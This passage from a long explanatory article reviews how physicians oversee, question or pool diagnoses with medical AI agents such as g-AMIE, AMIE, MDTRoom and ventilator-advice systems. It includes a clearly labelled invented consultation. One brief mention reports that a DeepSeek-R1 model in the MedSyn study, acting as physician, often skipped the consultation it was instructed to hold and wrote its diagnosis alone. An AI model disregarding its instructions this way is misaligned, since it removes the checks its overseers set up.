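| First-ranked diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Correct next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
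| Overall quality after review rated good | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

A language model scored the diagnoses and next steps against the scenario's answers, and physicians rated the rest. The raters found that g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice in none of its interviews, compared with 15% of the physicians' interviews and 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But only one rater judged each interview, and what counts as individual advice is unclear. When three raters marked earlier AMIE conversations for advice, they agreed on 80% of the turns.

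The comparison probably understates what the clinicians can do. They had no training in interviewing by text or in withholding a diagnosis, and medical schools often teach physicians to form a diagnosis as they take the history. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, also lists the unfamiliar text chat as a limitation of two earlier AMIE studies with actors. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using their figures to measure how these professions perform in practice. The results are better evidence that g-AMIE can do this restricted job than that clinicians do their usual work badly.

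Physicians spent about 40% less time overseeing g-AMIE than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full consultation by text. However, this compares two separate studies and leaves out the time for any follow-up consultation that the overseeing physician requests. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, the overseeing physicians described the work as demanding.

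The results were weakest for the physicians' edits, which improved g-AMIE's differential diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. By the same measure, edits improved the primary care physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios. A good draft leaves less room for improvement, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the contrast may partly be regression toward the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move closer to the average when measured again. They add that some useful edits, such as telling a patient when to seek urgent help, are hard to score. Even so, the independent physicians judged that the overseer had not edited g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. In this study, the approval step gave patients an accountable physician but did not reliably improve their diagnoses.

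### AMIE in a primary care clinic

Google has since tried AMIE with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, where Microsoft also plans to test MAI-DxO. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. *The Lancet* has published a peer-reviewed version, which Google announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

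In this study, unlike in g-AMIE's design, a physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it, and AMIE told patients which diagnoses they might discuss at the appointment. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary, but no draft plan to approve. The study therefore tested whether AMIE could interview patients safely and pass on the information it collected, not whether a physician could oversee it afterwards.

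No supervisor had to stop a chat. The preprint reports that supervisors stepped in with a comment three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives the *Lancet* figures as one hallucination (a false statement made up by the model) and clinical clarifications in five cases. Both sets of numbers are low, but the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

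Of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE had ranked the eventual diagnosis first in 56%, among its top three in 75%, and somewhere on its list in 90%. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of these patients. Many of those unconfirmed diagnoses rested on the judgement of a clinician who could have read AMIE's list beforehand, which may have raised the agreement. Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues had not shown AMIE's plans to the clinicians, so the two sets of plans were independent.

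A prepared case helps only if the physician reads it. Clinicians reported having no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned. According to Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future*, clinicians reviewed the transcript before 44 visits, found it helpful for preparation in 33, and thought it could have changed their approach in 25. Requiring approval would at least make the physician open the case, but it would not ensure a careful reading.

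One clinician reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma as a possibility. Under g-AMIE's rules, the patient would not have seen that word until a physician decided to include it. Accuracy scores don't measure this benefit of physician approval.

The study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients fared better than they would have with an ordinary appointment. A larger, randomised comparison with standard care may help answer that question. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced this trial at the American provider Included Health, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing.

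### Preparing material for a tumour board

Agents can also prepare a case for a group. Before a tumour board meets, someone has to collect the patient's scans, pathology reports and notes, and organise them for the specialists to discuss. Microsoft has built a healthcare agent orchestrator for this work, in partnership with Stanford, Johns Hopkins and other university hospitals.

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University, reports that the system coordinates agents for radiology, pathology and clinical data, and can detect conflicts in the material. The commentary says the system cuts preparation from hours to minutes, but gives no rate of errors or omissions. It also reports that clinicians think the system cannot replace the discussion. The time saved matters because several specialists attend each meeting, but a summary that omits an old biopsy could mislead all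 of them.

The board has a protection that g-AMIE's lone reviewer lacks. If the radiologist still reviews the images and the pathologist still examines the tissue, as in an ordinary meeting, each can catch mistakes in the agents' summary of their own field. This protection weakens if the specialists rely on the summary instead.

### Learning from the settings a clinician accepts

In intensive care, a clinician may have to approve many small decisions about the same patient. A ventilator, which supports breathing, needs repeated adjustment as the patient's lungs, blood gases and sedation change. Li, Tan and colleagues built a system that proposes each adjustment and learns from the clinician's response (*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning*, 2026).

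One agent reads the pressure and flow curves, and another combines them with the other measurements to identify problems. Further agents set the goals for the current phase of treatment and decide whether to change anything. If a change seems worthwhile, they choose a strategy, a ventilation mode and a few new settings. Ordinary program code, not a language model, then checks the proposal against fixed safety and device limits. The clinician sees the proposal only after this check.

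The physician can accept the proposal or reject it with a reason. After a rejection, an agent turns the reason into a constraint and sends the case back to the latest step that needs revising. If only one setting is wrong, for example, the system doesn't have to reconsider the whole strategy. In the published example, the clinician rejected the first proposal because it wasn't feasible locally and accepted the second.

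The system learns with a contextual bandit, a method that chooses among a fixed set of options based on the situation and adjusts later choices based on the results. The options are 12 kinds of preference, such as small cautious steps, a strong emphasis on protecting the lungs, or waiting when data are limited. The system keeps a separate profile for each clinician and updates it only when she accepts a proposal. The researchers define regret as the number of proposals she rejects in a cycle before accepting one. Over 100 cycles with one clinician, regret tended to fall.

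Li and colleagues also replayed past intensive care records and had the system predict the next setting clinicians recorded. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, the mean squared error fell from 0.343 for the model alone to 0.102 inside the system. Clinicians' overall rating of the proposals rose from 2.63 to 4.11 out of 5. Without the learned preferences, the error was 0.128 and the rating was 3.89, so most of the gain came from the rest of the workflow.

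These tests measure agreement with clinicians, not benefit to patients. Fewer rejections could mean that the proposals improved, or only that they came to match the approver's preferences. If a clinician habitually gives more oxygen than her patients need, a system that learns her preferences may start proposing too much as well. The fixed limits would block a dangerous setting but not a mediocre one. A system trained on its approver's preferences also gradually becomes less useful as a second opinion. Speed is a more practical concern, since a cycle averaged about five minutes with smaller models running on a local computer.

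### What the approver cannot see

Critics of this division of labour object that the physician who makes the final decision sees only the information the agents included in the case. She can reject the diagnosis, but may see no reason to if the agents left out the fact that would have changed her mind.

The first safeguard in g-AMIE is the full transcript, which sits beside the note so that the physician can check any statement against the patient's own words. This can catch important errors. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so its note treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. But checking every note against its transcript would take much of the time that the system is meant to save. The transcript also lacks answers to questions that were never asked, and g-AMIE did not cover about a third of the listed warning symptoms. Vedadi and colleagues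 reply that a good clinician would not ask about all of them either. That is reasonable, but a clinician who conducts the interview can return to a symptom when something in the patient's answer worries her.

Editable drafts let the physician correct the errors she notices. Vedadi and colleagues found that overseers consistently corrected invented details, but their edits seldom improved the diagnosis. The order of work may be part of the reason. In the 1980s, ATTENDING's users had to enter their own plan before they saw the program's critique. g-AMIE's overseer instead starts from a finished diagnosis, which can anchor her or lead her to accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Asking her to write down a provisional diagnosis from the transcript before she opens the note would reduce that risk, though it would take more time.

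The remaining safeguard is a set of rules for escalating a case to someone who can do more. In India, ASHABot answers community health workers' questions and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This works only when the system detects that it can't answer. With g-AMIE, the overseeing physicians make the decision, but they complained that the cockpit gave them too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient. One of g-AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital admission.

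The objection is more serious when the approver can see only what the agents have prepared. A clinician at the bedside can look at the patient before accepting a ventilator setting, and a pathologist at a tumour board can return to the slide. A physician who approves g-AMIE's cases from a distance has only the text, yet remains accountable for the decision. At K Health, an American online clinic, a chatbot takes the first history and suggests possible diagnoses, but a licensed clinician then reads the transcript and speaks with the patient. Vedadi and colleagues accept that their overseers might have decided differently if they could have collected information from patients themselves. Letting physicians do so would give up part of the 40% saving, but they could then ask questions the agents had missed.

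## Agents that advise and question a physician who leads

Some researchers want the physician to lead the reasoning from the start, instead of approving a case the agents have prepared. The agents would give her evidence, rival hypotheses and objections, and she would reach the diagnosis herself.

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue that "decision support" is the wrong name for most medical AI, because these systems give physicians ready-made conclusions that compete with their judgement. They describe two patients whose measurements match at one moment, although one is recovering and ready to go home and the other is getting worse and will soon need critical care. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both. A system that read the whole record could avoid this mistake,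 but the physician would still know things nobody had written down, such as how ill the patient looked yesterday.

Clinicians tend to favour this arrangement too. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), a field study in cardiothoracic intensive care, participants wanted clinicians to lead decisions and AI to assist with diagnosis. People usually prefer to stay in charge of their own work, so this preference doesn't show that patients would benefit. The better arguments for the arrangement concern how people reason after a machine gives them an answer.

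### Evidence for and against the physician's own ideas

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) proposes what he calls evaluative AI. He is a computer scientist, not one of the Millers who worked on the earlier medical programs. He asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to decide, even when unsure, and then justifies the advice. Prudence asks what you intend to do, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never tells you what to decide. Miller thinks most AI advice is like Bluster's and should be like Prudence's. In a survey during one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but people might prefer Prudence without making better decisions.

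According to Miller, some people accept recommendations that are wrong (over-reliance), and others reject recommendations that are right (under-reliance). He cites experiments in which most participants paid little attention to explanations, which designers had hoped would reduce both errors. More recently, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reported on a *Nature Medicine* study of physicians and lay people, which suggests that adding explanations to an AI recommendation can do more harm than good in some situations.

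Miller believes such explanations answer the wrong question. They explain why the machine chose melanoma, but the physician wants to know what would account for the mark on the patient's back. If she suspects a different diagnosis, they give her little help with it.

He also draws on a 2003 study by Rudolph, in which trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The trainees who did best settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Agents that wait for the physician's hypothesis and then test it, as ATTENDING did with anaesthetic plans, would support that habit.

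Miller sketches how this could work for a mark on the skin. From seven possible diagnoses, the system highlights three plausible ones without ranking them: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. If the physician selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the evidence for it (the mark's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour). She can ask for the same two lists for melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin images. Such a system still influences the physician even though it gives no verdict, because she may never consider a diagnosis that it has filtered out.

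Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it compares how probable the finding is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. With the earlier test, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, a positive result is nine times as probable in a patient with the disease as in one without it, so it multiplies the odds of disease by nine. Odds of 1 to 9 become even, the same rise from 10% to 50% that Bayes' theorem gave. The weight doesn't include the starting probability, so the physician can supply her own.

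In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who saw evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied less on the machine, but their under-reliance was slightly higher than that of people who received recommendations. Under-reliance could do more harm as machines improve. On the journal cases, MAI-DxO was right more than twice as often as generalist physicians, and a physician who never saw its answer would lose some of that advantage.

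Miller accepts that his proposal is more work for the physician, who must weigh two lists for each of three diseases instead of reading a recommendation. People may also ignore the evidence, just as they ignored explanations. He would therefore reserve evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to think. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) similarly thought help with reasoning would be most useful in unusual cases. Where guidelines already settle the decision, they wanted the AI only to confirm their plan.

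This largely answers the objection that physicians don't have time to question a panel about simple cases such as a sore throat. But the physician still has the same problem as the moderator in MDAgents, because she has to recognise that a case is complex before she asks for help.

### Two opposed cases

Evaluative AI relies on the physician to ask about alternatives, which a busy or overconfident physician may not do. Federico Cabitza and his colleagues in Milan have designed a "judicial" protocol in which the system presents the case for two competing diagnoses. The physician sees an alternative without having to ask for it, and acts as the judge. They contrast this protocol with "oracular" systems, which give a single authoritative answer, as the Greek Oracle programs did.

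*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested the protocol on 18 difficult X-rays of possible vertebral fractures. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists first recorded their own decisions, then decided again using maps that highlighted the parts of the image supporting each of the opposing diagnoses. Accuracy rose by 0.24 overall, apparently 24 percentage points, and the improvement among experienced users on complex cases was statistically significant (p = 0.045). Confidence also rose, especially on complex cases.

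The study was small and exploratory, and because participants judged every image twice, some of the gain may come from the second look. Since no group received an ordinary recommendation, the results also can't show that two opposed maps work better than one answer. Less experienced users benefited less, and Cabitza and colleagues suspect mental load was the reason. If they are right, the clinicians who most need help may be the least able to judge between two arguments.

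*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a further study that includes the missing comparison. Medical students and clinicians first diagnose five cases with a traditional system, which gives one recommendation and an explanation. They then diagnose five more with a judicial system, which presents arguments for two diagnoses. Some participants get both arguments from a single system, while others get them from two systems that each defend one diagnosis, an arrangement closer to a panel. The researchers also ask participants whether they felt steered, whether the decision felt like their own, and whether they felt responsible for it. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the design. Because everyone uses the traditional system first, practice could explain part of any difference between the two conditions.

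Two opposing arguments cover every possibility when the question is whether a vertebral fracture is present, but a fever can have dozens of causes. If the system argues for two of them and the patient has a third, even a careful judge will choose wrongly unless she can reject both. Equally polished arguments can also make a weak alternative look stronger than it is.

Comparing alternatives may still benefit the physician in the long run, because someone who mostly accepts answers could lose the skill to question them. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) gave 628 people either ordinary one-sided explanations of the AI's choice or explanations that contrasted it with the choice a person would probably make. The contrasting explanations did more to improve people's skill at deciding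 independently, without making their decisions less accurate.

### Findings that a clinician can correct

In their *Nature* comment *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) take the multidisciplinary team meeting as their model. At these meetings, the pathologist reports the tumour's grade rather than expecting the surgeon to read the slide, the radiologist describes how far the tumour has spread, and everyone can discuss treatment in those terms. Banerji and colleagues want clinical AI to use these shared concepts.

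One proposal is to use concept bottleneck models, which work in two steps. The model first estimates concepts such as a tumour's stage and grade from the raw data, then uses them to predict an outcome or recommend a treatment. If it gets the stage wrong, clinicians can correct the stage and the model will revise its recommendation. Some versions also measure how much a prediction depends on patterns outside the named concepts, so the team can investigate or discard predictions that depend on them heavily.

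Banerji and colleagues compare this with software that highlights the pixels it used to classify a mole. Even an experienced dermatologist may not know whether those pixels mean anything, so the explanation adds to her mental load. But she can check an irregular border or uneven colour at once.

These models still make a recommendation, which puts them closer to Bluster than to Prudence, but the physician can intervene before they reach a conclusion. But if the team has misread the stage in the same way as the model, nobody will object. The *Nature* piece also proposes this approach without testing it with a working team. Asking a panel of language models to list their concepts would not be enough to apply it, because the conclusion they write may not follow from the list.

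### The patient's place in the team

Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help establish what matters to the people a decision affects. The 2023 proposal by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) for a diagnostic team of patient, clinician and AI starts there, basing the team's shared goals on the patient's values, preferences and circumstances.

AHRQ gives the example of Ms. Hopkins, a 72-year-old with high blood pressure whose smart watch has warned her three times in a month about an abnormal heart rhythm. She felt nothing and didn't trust the watch, so she waited until her yearly check-up to mention the warnings. Her electrocardiogram is normal, but Ms. Hopkins asks whether she needs more tests because her sister has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can come and go. The watch has data from days when no clinician was present. The clinician can judge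 how reliable that kind of watch is, and Ms. Hopkins can say how much testing she is willing to have.

In this triad, the clinician makes sure each role is clear and aligns the goals with the patient's values. The AI monitors, summarises and sends alerts. AHRQ insists on calling the AI a team member rather than a tool, but this division of work doesn't depend on the label. AHRQ also accepts that AI will sometimes diagnose independently instead of supporting a clinician, as one system already does for diabetic eye disease.

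AHRQ also warns about workload. Clinicians could open the electronic record to find data from many patients with no clinical context, and people who receive too many alerts stop responding to them. AHRQ recommends that an AI present clear, concise output at the right time and frequency. The same advice applies to an agent that challenges the physician, since a physician will soon ignore one that objects to everything.

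### MDTRoom, a debate the physician can interrupt

MDTRoom comes closest to putting a physician in charge of a working panel of agents. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, designed it for rare diseases after asking eight clinicians to try an early version of the Multi-Agent Conversation framework. All eight had trouble following which agent had used which evidence. Seven found disagreement between agents useful but hard to detect. One said that a doctor who disagrees in a real meeting interrupts, whereas the agents' conflicting views appeared in neighbouring paragraphs with nothing to flag them. Another complained that by the time she noticed an agent had misread a test, it had already based several suggestions on the mistake.

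In *Beyond Single Systems*, Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) call this problem compound opacity. In their example, an oncologist asks why five agents recommended drugs instead of surgery for a lung cancer. She has to find out what each agent concluded from the scans and records, and how each conclusion affected the next agent's.

In MDTRoom, the physician first describes the case in ordinary prose. A language model sorts her description into categories such as symptoms, laboratory results and imaging, and she corrects any errors. She then chooses specialist agents from a pool that covers different organ systems and diagnostic roles. This gives her control over the panel, but it also means that her first impression can influence which specialties are represented. If she is convinced that the problem is in the joints, she may not include an agent that would consider the heart.

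The screen has three parts. On the left, the evidence view keeps the patient's data visible throughout. Coloured badges on each item show which agents relied on it, for which diagnosis, and with what support from guidelines or research. If two agents draw different conclusions from the same scan, the scan gets a conflict badge.

The middle of the screen shows the debate, round by round. Each agent has a card with its current hypothesis, the number of findings it used and whether that hypothesis has changed. The physician can open a card to read the agent's reasoning, or return to an earlier round to see the panel's positions. A bar for each round shows how support is divided among the diagnoses.

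A third view lists the agents' disagreements. Each entry names the agents and hypotheses involved, and the physician can use it to find the disputed data, compare how the agents applied the evidence, or ask them to reconsider. The system marks a conflict as resolved once the agents agree, though they may still be wrong.

The physician can correct the agents during the debate. She selects one or more findings, writes an instruction, and chooses which agents will receive it. For instance, she could tell only the kidney specialist that a high reading came from a contaminated sample. That agent then reconsiders its answer in a new round. The earlier rounds stay on screen so she can see what her correction changed.

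### The study of 12 clinicians

Kuai and colleagues compared MDTRoom with a reduced version that used the same model and agents but put everything into one transcript. In the reduced version, participants could reply to the discussion but couldn't direct a correction to selected agents. Each of the 12 participants used each version on one case and reached a working diagnosis. The researchers varied the order of the versions and which case went with each. Participants then rated their experience from 1 to 7.

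| Participants' own ratings | MDTRoom | Single transcript | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the overall reasoning | 5.33 | 4.75 | 0.250 |
| Could follow changes of opinion | 6.17 | 3.75 | below 0.001 |
| Could see how agents used evidence | 5.83 | 3.92 | 0.003 |
| Could identify conflicts and their causes | 5.58 | 3.25 | 0.004 |
| Felt confident in the diagnosis | 5.67 | 5.42 | 0.531 |
| Could correct one agent without restarting | 5.83 | 3.67 | 0.004 |
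| Could intervene in time | 5.42 | 3.92 | 0.031 |
| Felt like an active collaborator | 6.08 | 4.00 | 0.004 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.83 | 5.42 | 0.015 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 3.67 | 4.33 | 0.201 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, MDTRoom made the agents easier to follow and correct, but it did not significantly improve participants' overall understanding or their confidence in the diagnosis. All 12 participants preferred MDTRoom.

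In interviews, seven participants described coming to the debate with a diagnosis in mind and opening the cards of agents that agreed or disagreed with it. This is close to what Miller recommends, provided they read the disagreements as carefully as the agreements. Four started from the panel's final consensus and worked backwards to see which agents had changed position. MDTRoom does not make physicians commit to a diagnosis first, so those who start from the consensus could anchor on it, much as an overseer could anchor on g-AMIE's note.

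The lower mental demand is encouraging, but the comparison was with a long transcript. No participant worked without agents or with a single short recommendation, so the study can't show whether leading a panel is less tiring than ordinary practice. Kuai and colleagues expect that clinicians handling routine cases may prefer a concise recommendation.

A more serious gap is that the study doesn't report diagnostic accuracy. Participants reached diagnoses, but the published measures cover how they felt about the process. The participants were also an unusual group. Ten of the 12 were 27 or younger, and one was a 20-year-old in radiology with a year's experience. The researchers recruited only people familiar with the two cases, although physicians facing a rare disease often aren't familiar with it. MDTRoom works with text and structured records, so the study didn't test how a physician would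 question an agent's reading of a scan or slide.

### An invented consultation

The following case is invented. It illustrates how a physician could lead a panel and is not evidence that the method works.

A 68-year-old woman has had stiff, painful shoulders, tiredness and fevers for five weeks. Blood tests show marked inflammation. Her physician writes down three possibilities before consulting the panel of AI agents. She ranks polymyalgia rheumatica first, followed by rheumatoid arthritis and cancer. Polymyalgia rheumatica is an inflammatory disease of older people that causes shoulder stiffness and usually improves quickly with steroids. The physician then asks the panel whether it would be safe to start steroids today. Because of the fever, she assigns an infectious disease agent to propose hypotheses.

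A knowledge agent searches the record and adds three findings, each with a link to its source. Another doctor noted a heart murmur eight years ago. The patient received a prescription for painkillers after a tooth extraction seven weeks ago, and last week's urine test showed a trace of blood. The agent also reports that nobody has tested her blood for bacteria.

The hypothesis agent adds endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves. Bacteria from the mouth can enter the blood when a dentist removes a tooth, and then settle on a damaged valve. The infection would explain the fever, the pain and the blood in the urine. The agent also says that the murmur may be harmless and that any probability it gave would lack a sound basis.

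Then the challenger argues against polymyalgia. The disease doesn't explain the blood in the urine, and it doesn't usually cause a fever as high as the patient's 38.7°C. A good response to steroids would not confirm the diagnosis, because steroids can ease the pain of an infection while making the infection harder for the body to fight. The physician replies that a simple bladder infection could explain the urine result. The challenger accepts this but points out that the fever began weeks before the result.

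The physician now does two things the agents can't. She listens to the patient's heart and hears a murmur louder than the one described in the old note. She also asks about headaches, jaw pain and changes in vision, and the patient has none. These can be signs of an inflammation of the arteries that sometimes occurs with polymyalgia and can cause blindness. If the patient had them, delaying steroids would be dangerous.

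The physician recommends admission, but the patient looks after her husband and wants to go home with something for the pain. They agree on three separate blood cultures that afternoon, before any steroids or antibiotics, and an ultrasound of the heart the next morning. She will return at once if she feels worse or her vision changes. The hypothesis agent has also suggested a whole-body scan for cancer, but the physician puts it off because the result wouldn't affect whether steroids were safe that day.

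By the next day, the same mouth bacterium is growing in all three cultures, and the ultrasound shows a growth on a heart valve. The physician diagnoses endocarditis, explains it to the patient and admits her for antibiotics, while her daughter stays with the husband.

| Duty | Who carries it out | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Physician | Name the decision to make and write a first list before seeing the agents' |
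| Choosing specialists | Physician | Include an agent from outside the field of her favourite explanation |
| Retrieval | Agents | Link every finding to the record or a published source |
| Hypotheses | Agents, after the physician's own | Give the findings that each candidate explains and fails to explain |
| Objections | Agents | Test the leading explanation, especially when it is the physician's |
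| Stated uncertainty | Agents | Report missing data, conflicting evidence and estimates with no sound basis |
| Weighing the patient's wishes | Physician, with the patient | Learn which risks, delays and burdens the patient will accept |
| Stopping and deciding | Physician | End the discussion, choose the test or treatment, and answer for the choice |

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) specifies a role similar to the agents' half of this table for software that supports the diagnosis of osteoporosis and spinal fractures. The software provides possible diagnoses with evidence, a suggested work-up, notes on uncertainty and cited sources, but does not make the final diagnosis. It also records whether the clinician accepts, changes or rejects its suggestions, and the later diagnosis. With enough of these records, a hospital could check how often its physicians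 were right to disagree with the software.

The duty to end the discussion is harder to specify. In *MedSyn*, Sayin, Schlicht and colleagues (2025) give it to the physician, who questions an assistant model over several turns and writes the diagnosis when she is confident. They have tested this only with language models playing the physician. One, a version of DeepSeek-R1, often skipped most of the discussion and wrote the diagnosis on its own, although it was instructed to consult the assistant. A hurried human could do the same, and then the questions and objections would make no difference.

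*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) argues that advice is legitimate only if it convinces the people it is for and the adviser has actively sought as many and as varied counter-arguments as possible. The paper anticipates the complaint that this standard is vague, since nobody can say whether five minutes of searching is enough. In a clinic, the physician can use a more practical rule and stop searching when none of the remaining objections would change what she does next. The music teacher's physician still had cancer on her list when she ordered the blood cultures, but ruling it out could wait.

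## The case for pooled or delegated decisions

A physician who leads a panel has to judge, in each case, whether to trust the agents or herself. Some researchers doubt that people do this well enough for one human to always make the final decision. They propose either computing a diagnosis from several independent answers, or letting a machine settle the cases it handles reliably and giving people the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not measurably improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 scored well above them on its own. This result gives both proposals some support.

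### Pooling ranked lists

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took the cases for *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians read short written cases and submit one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same text to five language models and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses. The physicians and the models did not see each other's diagnoses.

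People and models often use different names for the same disease, so a program first matches every diagnosis to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives each concept an ID number and a list of synonyms. The program standardizes spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looks for an exact match. This matched 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the program picks the entry closest in meaning, so "Chlamydia infection" becomes "Chlamydial infection". On phrases that already had an exact match, the two methods agreed 99.4% of the time. That is reassuring, but phrases without an exact match are presumably harder to match correctly.

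Each contributor then receives a weight, which the researchers calculated on a fifth of the cases and tested on the rest. Every weight starts at 1. In the simplest version, if k of n contributors get a training case right, each of those k gains (n − k)/n. With five contributors, one that is right when the other four are wrong gains 0.8, and none gains anything when all five are right. The rule therefore favours contributors that correctly diagnose cases the others miss. Each model has its own weight, but the physicians share one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

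Finally, the program scores each diagnosis by adding up its contributors' weights, each divided by the rank r that the contributor gave it:

score = sum of (weight / r)

A diagnosis ranked first earns the full weight, one ranked second earns half, and one ranked third earns a third. This rule comes from earlier work on pooling physicians' answers, including *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019).

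Suppose two physicians and a model each rank three possible diagnoses for a woman with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and the model's list carries 1.2 times the weight of each physician's. Physician A lists pneumonia, "PE" and heart failure. Physician B lists heart failure, "pulmonary embolus" and asthma. The model lists pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), "pulmonary embolism" and pneumonia. The program counts the three second-place names as one disease, a clot in the lung.

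| Diagnosis | Physician A (weight 1) | Physician B (weight 1) | Model (weight 1.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1.2/2 = 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Pneumonia | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0 | 1.2/3 = 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Heart failure | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Pericarditis | 0 | 0 | 1.2/1 = 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Asthma | 0 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

Pulmonary embolism gets the highest score although nobody ranked it first. If the program had treated the three names for it as separate diseases, none would have scored more than 0.60, and pneumonia would have ranked first.

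### Gains over physicians and over models

Zöller and colleagues analyzed 2,133 cases and 40,762 diagnosis lists from almost 3,700 physicians, most of them still in training. Pooled diagnoses from several physicians were more accurate than one physician's, though the gains shrank as the group grew. Adding a language model nearly always raised accuracy further, and adding either of the two best models raised it more than adding another physician did.

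Adding one physician's list also improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician and the five pooled together beat 85% of physicians on the cases those physicians had diagnosed. The improvement was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the best.

Zöller and colleagues explain that a less accurate contributor can help a more accurate one because the two make different errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those misses, an individual physician had listed the disease, usually in first place. Models also often listed correct diagnoses that physicians had missed. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so when a physician and a model are both wrong, they seldom choose the same disorder. Correct diagnoses therefore tend to get higher combined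 scores than wrong ones. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second model is less likely than a physician to suggest a diagnosis the first one missed.

Pooling helps less when errors overlap. If three people make independent errors and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.756 for p = 0.678. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants working without AI had an average accuracy of 0.678, and majority voting raised it only to 0.705. People who had AI help while diagnosing made less similar errors and gained more from voting. Contributors may therefore not need to work in isolation to make different errors, though isolation is easier to guarantee.

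Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in a clinic than in their study. The platform's editors choose instructive cases, which probably leaves out many easy ones and some very hard ones. The physicians also worked only from written cases, so the study may understate what they can add.

Another reason for caution is that the study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In a later study reported in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, reviewers judged that OpenAI's o1-preview matched or exceeded expert physicians at every stage of emergency cases. If the best model gains least from a physician's list, a better model may gain even less. But researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that 21 models named the right final diagnosis over 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, yet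 did poorly at producing a differential diagnosis earlier in the work-up, where physicians may still be able to contribute.

### Letting the model combine the answers

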